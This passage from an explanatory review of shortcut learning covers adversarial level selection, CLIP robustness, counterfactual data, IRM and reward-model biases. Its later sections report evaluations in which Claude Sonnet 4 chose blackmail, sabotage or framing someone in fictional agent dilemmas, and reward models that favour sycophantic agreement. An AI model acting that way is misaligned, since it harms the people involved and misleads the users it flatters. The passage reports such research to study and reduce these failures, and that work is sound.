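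Whether exceptions rule out the shortcut depends on how much reward it loses in each one. If it loses half the possible reward in every exception, and the tolerance is 1%, exceptions must make up more than 2% of the levels to rule it out. This is consistent with the maze results, where mild exceptions had little effect. The theorem doesn't imply that training will choose the shortcut, because a policy with the intended goal is also acceptable. Which one training finds may depend on which is easier to learn.

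### Choosing the situations where the agent fails

The alternative is to stop drawing training levels at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary, a second program that chooses levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall is called regret. If *V*(π; Λ) is the average reward of policy π on a mixture of levels Λ, training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

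$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \Bigl[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda)\Bigr]$$

The adversary can choose a mixture made up only of exceptions. A shortcut policy that loses half the reward in each exception then has a regret of 0.5, fifty times the tolerance of 1%, however rare exceptions were originally. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within the tolerance is within 1% of the best reward on every mixture of the same levels, including the one it meets in use. An adversary that looked for low rewards instead would work less well, because it could choose mazes that no agent can solve.

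To test this, the researchers built three maze games with a mouse and varied the share of exceptions from 0.001% to 10%. The table shows roughly how many exceptions the agent needed to pursue the intended goal with randomly drawn training levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Shortcut | Exceptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | go to the top left corner | 10% |
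| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect too many keys | 10% |

The share of exceptions needed before a model dropped the shortcut differed by a factor of ten between two games in which a mouse looks for cheese, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

The researchers compared two kinds of adversary. One stores levels with high regret and shows them to the agent again. The other also makes small changes to those levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both were reliable with 1% exceptions. The adversary that edits levels did best when it could calculate regret exactly by solving each maze. It then prevented the shortcut in all three games at every share of exceptions tested, down to 0.001%.

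Such exact calculations are rarely possible outside simple games. The more practical versions estimated the best possible reward from the highest score so far on the same level. In Keys and Chests, this made the adversary that edits levels less reliable than random selection. The exceptions had many keys but few chests, so the agent seldom got a high score by chance. The estimates were too low, which made the regret look small, so the adversary passed over the levels it should have chosen.

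If the original levels contain no exceptions, an adversary that only replays those levels cannot find any. The adversary that edits levels could still prevent the shortcut, but only when its edits could create exceptions, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that developers know the shortcut in advance, but they do assume that developers can train the agent on the exceptions the adversary finds and that the reward in those levels is correct. Developers can usually train on such exceptions in a simulator, but a hospital can't generate real patients with unusual combinations of disease and scanner. The reward may also be wrong in rare situations that its designers didn't consider, and an adversary that shows those situations more often would give any such mistake more influence on training.

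## Whether very large datasets remove shortcuts

A very large dataset might already contain enough exceptions that developers don't have to create or search for them. In 400 million pictures with the same proportions as Waterbirds, about 4.7 million would show a waterbird on land. The background would still predict the bird as well as before, but a network could hardly memorise so many exceptions, and some would be as difficult as any it later had to classify. That would largely remove the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, but not the statistical skew, which depends on the proportion of exceptions. Pictures from across the web may also include a higher proportion of exceptions than Waterbirds does.

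The best evidence for this view comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, so it can classify pictures without further training by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a cow". Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet-trained models lose 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP loses 6.

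### More pictures, more variety or captions

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. To separate them, Fang and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on unusual pictures too, so the measure subtracts the accuracy that one would expect from the ImageNet score:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

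Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the unusual pictures, and β is the relation between the two among ImageNet-trained models.

The number of training images does not seem to explain CLIP's advantage. Earlier studies found that training on a random subset of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

Captions don't seem to explain the improved robustness either. The researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with the usual class labels, and the two were about equally robust. They also experimented with 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training does improve robustness. A network that learned first from these photographs alone, and then from labels found by searching the captions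 for class names, reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the unusual test sets. CLIP-style training on the same collection reached 37.9% and 19.9%.

The remaining explanation is the mix of pictures, which Fang and colleagues consider the main cause. They reached this conclusion largely by elimination, and they compared collections without measuring how varied each one was. Their networks were also much less accurate than the original CLIP. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) concluded that the quality of the training data, not its quantity, matters for CLIP's robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question whether the data, the captions or the loss function mattered most.

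*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP is robust simply because its web training data contained pictures much like those in the tests. It removed the training pictures that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's training pictures do. The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet-trained models of similar accuracy.

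Captions also offered little protection in a later experiment. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, where 80% of the pictures had a background colour typical of their class. Training with captions made the model no more robust than ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

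However, effective robustness does not directly measure reliance on shortcuts. Several of the unusual test sets contain sketches or artworks, and a model that has seen many sketches will do better on them whether or not it uses backgrounds. In the terms of *OoD-Bench*, such a model has improved under a diversity shift, while shortcuts fail under a correlation shift.

### Watermarks and backgrounds in large models

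Li and colleagues tested whether large models rely on particular cues, including the watermark that ImageNet-trained networks associate with cartons. The table compares vision transformers of about the same size on the same three gaps as before, in percentage points.

| Model | Data before any fine-tuning | Carton gap | Watermark gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | ImageNet | 34 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
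| MAE, fine-tuned | ImageNet, without labels | 22 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| CLIP | OpenAI's collection | 12 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| CLIP | LAION-400M | 12 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| SWAG, last layer trained | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures | 6 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures | 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The models trained on larger collections all relied less on the watermark to recognise cartons, but none stopped using it. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public web collection, so more data of the same kind would probably not remove the shortcut. A CLIP model trained on the two-billion-picture version of LAION still gained 16 points on cartons when the watermark was added.

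Some of the improvement that people might credit to data has other causes. ResNet-50 loses 26.7 points across all classes when the watermark appears. A large vision transformer trained only on ImageNet loses 6.1, so most of the difference between ResNet-50 and CLIP on this measure can be closed without extra images. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, had about the same background gap as CLIP although it used only ImageNet.

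The results on backgrounds are mixed. SEER, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, had a slightly wider gap than the same network design trained on ImageNet (7.1 points against 6.4). Two models made by averaging several fine-tuned versions of CLIP also had slightly wider gaps than their ImageNet counterpart (7.8 and 7.2 against 6.9). A smaller version of SWAG showed the clearest increase, from 5.4 to 10.4, when the researchers trained only its last layer on ImageNet. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the gap fell to 4.4. Both versions had learned from the same 3.6 billion pictures, so the final training step determined whether the large model relied on backgrounds more or less than an ordinary one.

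### Animals in unusual places

Tests designed around ImageNet may miss the shortcuts that models learn from web data. Wang and colleagues therefore built CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran a CLIP model on every combination of animal and background. If the model's accuracy on an animal varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "hard" group. This left 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

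The next table shows the accuracy of other CLIP models, all with the same network design (ViT-L/14), in per cent.

| Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's collection | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| DFN-2B (strictly filtered) | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
| DataComp-1B (strictly filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

Training on five times as many LAION images reduced the drop by less than two points. Filtering the data and using larger networks both helped far more. With LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for a small model to 10.6 for the largest.

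ImageNet-trained networks generally had smaller drops than CLIP models, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that models learn different shortcuts from the two kinds of data. The difference is partly due to the test's design, because they chose the groups based on where a CLIP model failed, which was bound to make models with similar weaknesses look worse. The ImageNet networks still lost between 8 and 20 points.

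The photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. A flamingo in front of the sky is usually flying, while one in water is standing. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) re-examined CounterAnimal in *Concept Regions Matter*, using a method that hides one region of a picture at a time and measures how much CLIP's match between the picture and a label falls. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most to the wrong answer lay mainly in the background.

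By this measure, the background caused only 6.2% of CLIP's errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors therefore rose from about 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones, a small part of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

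This probably underestimates the role of the background. Suppose a spotted coat matches "jaguar" and "cheetah" about equally well in CLIP, and dry grass makes "cheetah" the better match. The animal still accounts for most of that match, so the method would attribute the error to the animal, although a different background would have prevented it.

Agarwal and colleagues then used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, and the share of its errors driven by the background rose to 15.6%. When they made the objects smaller, this share roughly doubled for most of the 18 CLIP-type models they tested.

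Increasing model size helped less here than on CounterAnimal. Three models trained on LAION-2B, from smallest to largest, were 59.7%, 60.2% and 61.6% accurate on the new settings, and each made background-driven errors on about 7% of pictures. Agarwal and colleagues recommend curated data, but the difference for ViT-L/14 was slight. The background drove 15.7% of its errors when it was trained on either filtered collection and 16.9% when it was trained on LAION-2B.

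### Shortcuts or trouble with names

Large models can also do badly on Waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for a large CLIP model and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a newer model that can answer questions about pictures. Neither was trained on the task, and both scored below a ResNet-50 with standard training on Waterbirds, which reached 74.9%.

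CLIP's score could mean that it relies on the background, or that it doesn't associate the words "landbird" and "waterbird" with the right birds. Few captions use either word, and "landbird" could describe any bird on land. CLIP's average accuracy was 60.0%, lower than it would get by always answering "landbird". A model that ignored the background but correctly classified 31.5% of waterbirds and about 68% of landbirds would have the same average and worst-group scores.

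*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers were, but much worse with ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

The results for dogs fit both explanations. On the six Spawrious tests, the same CLIP model had a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% to 92.4%, and on three of them it beat every method trained for the task. "Corgi" and "bulldog" are familiar words, which supports the idea that the problem with the birds was their names. But web photos of corgis, unlike those of ducks, have no typical landscape, so the background was less likely to mislead the model.

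The evidence for background reliance is stronger for Qwen3-VL. Roder and Schweighofer told it to ignore the background, and its performance dropped significantly without that instruction. But the instruction may have helped partly by making clear that "landbird" refers to a kind of bird. A better test would ask for the species, such as albatross or warbler, and then sort the answers into the two classes. It would also report accuracy for all four combinations of bird class and background. Misunderstanding a class name should lower accuracy for that class on both backgrounds, while a background shortcut should lower it only where the bird and background don't match.

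### Traces of the camera

Some cues in large datasets are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in a picture's pixels. These traces can predict what a picture shows, because people photograph different things in different ways. For instance, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots.

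A simple classifier using the internal features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet could identify the manufacturer of the camera that took a picture 23.8% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among the nine options. It could identify the picture's JPEG compression level, out of six options, 37.3% of the time.

To test whether correlations in the training data cause this sensitivity, the researchers gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting and varied how often the pictures in that class used it. The stronger the correlation, the more the compression affected the network's answers. Weak correlations barely reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, but strong ones clearly did.

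They also drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each from LAION, with a weaker, natural or stronger correlation between topic and camera settings, and trained CLIP-style networks on each set. Accuracy fell as the correlation got stronger, and the camera interfered most with recognition when the correlation was strongest. The sets were the same size, so the number of pictures can't explain the difference.

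The traces change a prediction mainly when they favour the wrong answer. In one test, a program labelled each picture by finding the most similar labelled examples. The researchers first gave the picture the same compression as the examples of its own class, then the same compression as the examples of all the other classes. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, for this test and for similar tests of resizing and of phones versus digital cameras.

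| Training of ResNet-50 | Compression | Resizing | Camera type | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| With colour changes, greyscale and blur | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| With an added layer that hides compression | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| With both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

The effects are small even in these deliberately unfavourable arrangements. They could matter more when the camera and the label are closely linked, as with hospital scanners.

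Generic augmentation works here but not against backgrounds, because blurring a picture destroys fine traces and leaves a lake in the background intact. The added layer targeted only compression but also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that weakening one cue strengthens another, although Stojnić and colleagues say the two results contradict each other. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave similar fine-grained traces, so one correction can weaken them together, whereas a background and a fire hydrant have little in common.

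### Choosing a subset

Developers rarely train on everything they collect, and selection can change the correlations. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested ways of choosing a small subset, or coreset, on ten datasets with known cues. They measured the correlation between a label *y* and a cue value *a* by

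$$B(y,a)=\frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a)}$$

and took the highest value in the dataset. For Waterbirds this is about 3.7, because 95% of waterbirds are on water but only 26% of all the birds are.

Random selection leaves the proportion of exceptions roughly unchanged but reduces their number. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set would contain only five or six images of waterbirds on land. In the experiments, classifiers trained on small random subsets kept a high average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

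Other methods rank examples by difficulty. Some use the mistakes or uncertainty of a network trained on the full dataset, and these tend to rank exceptions as difficult. On Waterbirds, one such ranking identified exceptions with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. Keeping the difficult examples can therefore weaken the correlation, and keeping the easy ones can strengthen it. Other methods use a pretrained network's features to measure how far a picture lies from typical ones. These hardly distinguished exceptions from other examples on the more realistic datasets, so they are less likely to strengthen or weaken a shortcut.

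A weaker correlation did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. Dharmasiri and colleagues point out that examples can be difficult for many reasons, and not all difficult examples help a classifier generalise. A blurred photo of a duck on a lake may rank as difficult as a clear photo of a duck in a forest. Very small subsets of typical examples can produce a high average accuracy that hides poor results in the rare groups.

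## Varied examples in training language models

Text is harder to diversify than photographs because the spurious cue and the intended feature often consist of the same words. Much of the research uses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads one sentence (the premise) and judges whether a second one (the hypothesis) follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.

The cues in this task come mostly from the way people write the examples. For SNLI, a widely used dataset, paid workers read a photo caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, so negation words predict "contradiction". High word overlap predicts "follows" because reusing a sentence's words is an easy way to write one that follows from it. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) note in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that even "cat" and "sleeping" are linked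 to contradictions in SNLI.

### Editing a text until its label changes

One remedy is counterfactually augmented data, which people produce by editing a text just enough to change its correct label. Suppose a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. If an editor replaces "eating" with "drinking", the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

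In counterfactual editing, an editor changes just enough of an example to change its correct label. Every word the editor leaves alone then occurs once with each label, which breaks its link to the label even if nobody had noticed that link. The editor therefore only has to know what makes an answer right, whereas developers who swap backgrounds and keep the label have to know which cue to change.

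But this also applies to intended features that the editor leaves alone, as Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In the pizza example, the word "two" appears in both versions, so it seems useless. A model trained on such pairs may miss the contradiction when the hypothesis mentions three children.

Their linear model shows how harmful this can be. Suppose four intended features are equally informative, and one cue is as informative as all four together. The table gives the mean squared difference between a trained model's output and that of the best model that ignores the cue, assuming unlimited data.

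| Training data | Cue becomes random in use | Cue reverses in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| With edits to one intended feature | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| With edits to all four | 0 | 0 |

Editing one feature makes the model ignore both the cue and three good features, so it is worthwhile only if the cue would otherwise cause a lot of harm.

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted people's edits to SNLI by kind and trained a language model, RoBERTa, on one kind at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited. They compared the results with those from training on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent on examples that people made with different kinds of edit.

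| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on word swaps or insertions helped with the same kind of edit and hurt with the other kinds in the table. Training on phrase replacements helped more broadly, probably because they cover many different changes. The worse results on other kinds of edit show a failure to generalise, but not that the model had started using another unintended cue. It may have stopped using some of the intended features, as in the linear model.

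The results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Adding word swaps to the training data improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested, including changed quantities (from 61.0% to 70.8%). Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited.

### When the edits strengthen a cue

People who edit examples also have habits, which can strengthen a spurious correlation. In SNLI, most hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and the edited data increased that share. Joshi and He tested models on hypotheses that contain a negation word but don't contradict the premise. Models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On another test, which adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, the accuracies were 49.6% and 57.5%.

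This comes closer to a replacement cue, because the models' behaviour suggests they relied more on negation. But the experiment didn't show that they had first come to rely less on some other cue, so the editors may just have strengthened a cue that was already there.

The evidence on word overlap concerns only the data, not the behavior of models trained on it. Among hypotheses that share more than 90% of their words with the premise, a larger proportion follow from the premise in the edited data. Models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on a test designed to expose reliance on word overlap, which was too low to show whether editing had made them worse.

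### More varied edits

The usual reply is to make the edits more varied. Joshi and He tested this by adding one kind of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI, a dataset with a wider range of texts, rose with the number of kinds of edit. Since the training set stayed the same size, the improvement must have come from the mix of edits.

Collecting more edits in the same way was less successful. Edited SNLI data helped on MNLI only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary examples worked better, probably because each new one can add different intended features, while editors keep making similar changes. Edited and ordinary data gave similar accuracy with BERT (60.2% and 59.7%), but ordinary data did better with RoBERTa (73.8% against 70.0%), which was pretrained on more text.

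Joshi and He suggest using a text generator to fill in different parts of each sentence, then asking people to label the results. Polyjuice, a generator by Wu and colleagues, works similarly. This approach should reduce the influence of editors' habits, because the program can choose which words to change. People would still have to check the labels, and the generator could introduce its own patterns into the text, as image generators do in pictures.

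### Balancing every word

Developers can also add or remove examples until no single word predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this is never enough, using a training set of four short reviews:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Suppose a model is trained to classify sentiment from four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "not good" and "very bad" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but the two words together determine it. The model could learn what "not" means, or it could memorise the four phrases. If it memorised that "very good" is positive, it would misjudge "not very good".

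The developer could then balance pairs of words as well, but that would leave nothing to learn from these examples. More generally, if the developer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, the texts no longer predict their labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

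The dilemma depends on a very broad definition of "spurious". Schwartz and Stanovsky start from a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that any link between a single word and a label is spurious, because some context, such as sarcasm, can always reverse it. They extend this to combinations of words. By that standard, almost anything a model could learn from text is spurious. If "spurious" instead means "unlikely to hold when the model is used", developers can balance word overlap and leave "not good" alone. Balancing the backgrounds in Waterbirds similarly doesn't make the bird's shape less informative. Deciding which combinations to leave alone is difficult in text, because no mask separates the cue from the meaning as an image mask separates a bird from its background.

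The toy example also shows only that a model could memorise the pairs. Four examples are easy to memorise, and a model already trained on English is unlikely to treat "not good" as an arbitrary code.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race, in which developers filter out the examples that a model finds easy and larger models soon solve the rest. The best accuracy on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, rose from 47% to 93%, and on a similar test, WinoGrande, from 79% to 90%. They interpret these gains as larger models finding subtler cues, but better common-sense reasoning could also have produced them.

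Their other objection is that balancing can remove real knowledge. A model should have a default answer when asked who the US president is, but the right answer is different if the question is about 2019 or about the television series *The West Wing*. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave Joe Biden as the default in 2022. That default was useful but unstable, and it has since become wrong. They would rather give models more context and let them ask for clarification than remove such defaults.

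This objection is strongest for a model that learns facts from the balanced dataset. A language model usually learns them earlier, from ordinary text. Balancing a later, smaller dataset wouldn't erase that knowledge, although it could teach the model not to use it.

### Comparing sources instead of balancing them

Instead of balancing the data, a developer can train on several sources and penalise features whose link to the label differs between them, as invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots. For each, they created a cue in three ways: inserting a word that usually matched the label, letting a hidden factor affect both cue and label, and selecting examples in which cue and label agreed.

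With inserted words, for example, the cue matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) beat standard training in all nine combinations of dataset and method, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on film plots with inserted words, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than standard training on new examples in which the cue still predicted the label as it had in training.

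These results look much better than most earlier ones for IRM, but the task suited the method. There was only one planted cue, so two environments were enough. The researchers also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT, so the tests don't show how IRM performs when the whole network is trained.

A less artificial test used biographies, where gender is a cue for profession. In one training environment, 99% of the people had the gender typical of their profession. In the other, 80% did, and in the test nobody did. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, it rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%. A biography reveals gender in several ways, such as names and pronouns, but all of these cues are less reliable in the second environment, so two environments can still reveal that they are spurious.

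The last test added actors' names to film reviews, mostly "Morgan Freeman" to positive ones and "Adam Sandler" to negative ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Unmodified reviews | Name matches the label | Name is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 |
| IRM, strong penalty | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 |

IRM with a strong penalty greatly reduced the influence of the names, but it also lost 4.3 points of accuracy on unmodified reviews. Those reviews had no added names that could have helped either model, so the penalty probably suppressed some useful features too. A weaker penalty kept overall accuracy slightly above that of standard training (74.5% against 73.9%), but the names still had most of their effect. Grunenwald and colleagues didn't test whether the model relied more on other cues, so the lower accuracy isn't evidence that other cues replaced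 the names.

Developers would also have to find environments in which the cue varies. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dranker and colleagues, in which IRM helped little with natural language inference when the environments were genres of text. IRM worked better when the researchers built the environments around a known cue.

### Cues in reward models

Classifiers like these have one right answer per text, whereas the reward models used to train chat assistants learn from people's choices between answers. Reward models can pick up cues other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures the effect of paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks.

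Agreement with the user is another cue. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each had given the correct option the highest score. When the user suggested an answer, all five favoured agreement to a statistically significant degree, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), planting a sycophantic opening in the training data lowered a standard reward model's score by 11.4 points. Reward models can therefore learn this cue from their training examples, which suggests that better examples could reduce their reliance on it.

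*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes two main ways developers have changed training data to reduce bias in reward models. Singhal and colleagues balanced the length of the preferred and rejected answers. A later method, Crome, uses counterfactual edits to train the reward model to distinguish real improvements from changes in style. Crome could in principle address several spurious cues at once, whereas most other corrections address only one.

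It is still unclear whether balanced comparisons remove a spurious correlation or replace it with another. The clearest evidence of replacement comes from Lamparth and colleagues' test of a length penalty, which did not change the training examples. With the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.

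They had reason to expect such a shift, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A reward model trained on answers of equal length would also score them higher if confidence still predicted people's choices. But part of the shift may come from brevity, since leaving out a caveat is an easy way to shorten an answer, and balanced comparisons wouldn't directly reward short answers.

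Corrections can also overshoot. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the adjustment reversed the length bias in the four newer models, which then favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original link with length.

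### Training models to behave well

Developers who train a model to behave ethically can't show it every situation, so they hope it will learn the principle from the examples they choose. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which examples teach behavior that carries over to new situations.

The researchers' main tests were three kinds of fictional dilemma in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average. The researchers trained it further on different sets of written examples. Two of the sets in the table differ only in size.

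| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations had surprisingly little effect unless the examples also explained the reasons for the behaviour. The advice set never showed the AI itself facing a dilemma and had about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set, but it worked just as well.

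The two approaches differed more clearly on separate automated audits, which put the model in a wider range of situations. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour there, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on similar dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on examples so similar to a test makes the test less useful for detecting the wider problem.

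The results could mean that the model had learned to recognise the test, which would be a shortcut, or that it had learned only to refuse blackmail. The researchers didn't vary the features of the dilemmas after training to see which ones the model used. Before training, they did find that Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one of the sabotage scenarios when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. Repeating that comparison after training would show whether the new examples had weakened the name's effect.

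### Breadth and quality

The quality of the answers mattered more to the advice data's success than how much the examples differed from the test. A model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's description of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. Without a similar step for the users' questions, the rate was 2%.

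Another experiment tested variety more directly. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas involved an agent with tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues took existing training tasks that contained harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions, without changing the requests. Although the tools were never useful, behaviour in the three dilemmas improved faster than with the original tasks, by a small but significant amount.

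The model may have stopped treating the presence of tools as a sign that its safety training didn't apply. But the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together and didn't test either as a cue. They favour the explanation that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AIs. In *OoD-Bench*'s terms, that would be a diversity shift.

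Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on material in a very different form, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents and of high-quality chats lasted through later training with rewards. The researchers conclude that diverse data are crucial, but the documents also added new information about how Claude should behave, so variety alone doesn't explain their effect.

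Training aimed at a test can also improve behavior outside it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training for ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once, and their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Aiming at several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed with a trick that suited only one. The audits may also have been closer to the training than those in *Teaching Claude Why*, since each project dealt with one well-defined problem.

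The difference between the test and the training data matters for all these claims. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to recognising forks. A familiar kind of fork seen from a familiar angle is an easy test, and a two-tined wooden fork lit from an unusual direction is a much harder one. The essay argues that most evaluations are like the easy test, and that giving a chatbot control over important decisions would be like the harder one.

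Anthropic's experience since then has been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general assessment, which does not report an experiment, describes training that fails to carry over to new situations but gives no evidence that the model had replaced one cue with another.

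## How to test whether a new cue has replaced the old one

If a classifier retrained on varied backgrounds scores better on unusual ones, it relies less on the background, but the score doesn't show which cues it uses now. On UrbanCars, a background test alone would have missed the wider accuracy gap for the object beside the car.

To find a replacement cue, the developer has to compare the old and new models on other cues as well. Suppose someone has retrained a bird classifier on Waterbirds pictures with generated backgrounds. An audit would then have five steps:

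1. List the candidate cues. Some come from the original data, such as watermarks or the bird's position. Others could have arrived with the new data, such as cut edges or traces of the image generator. The list should include combinations, because the background and the source of a picture can predict the bird together when neither does so alone.
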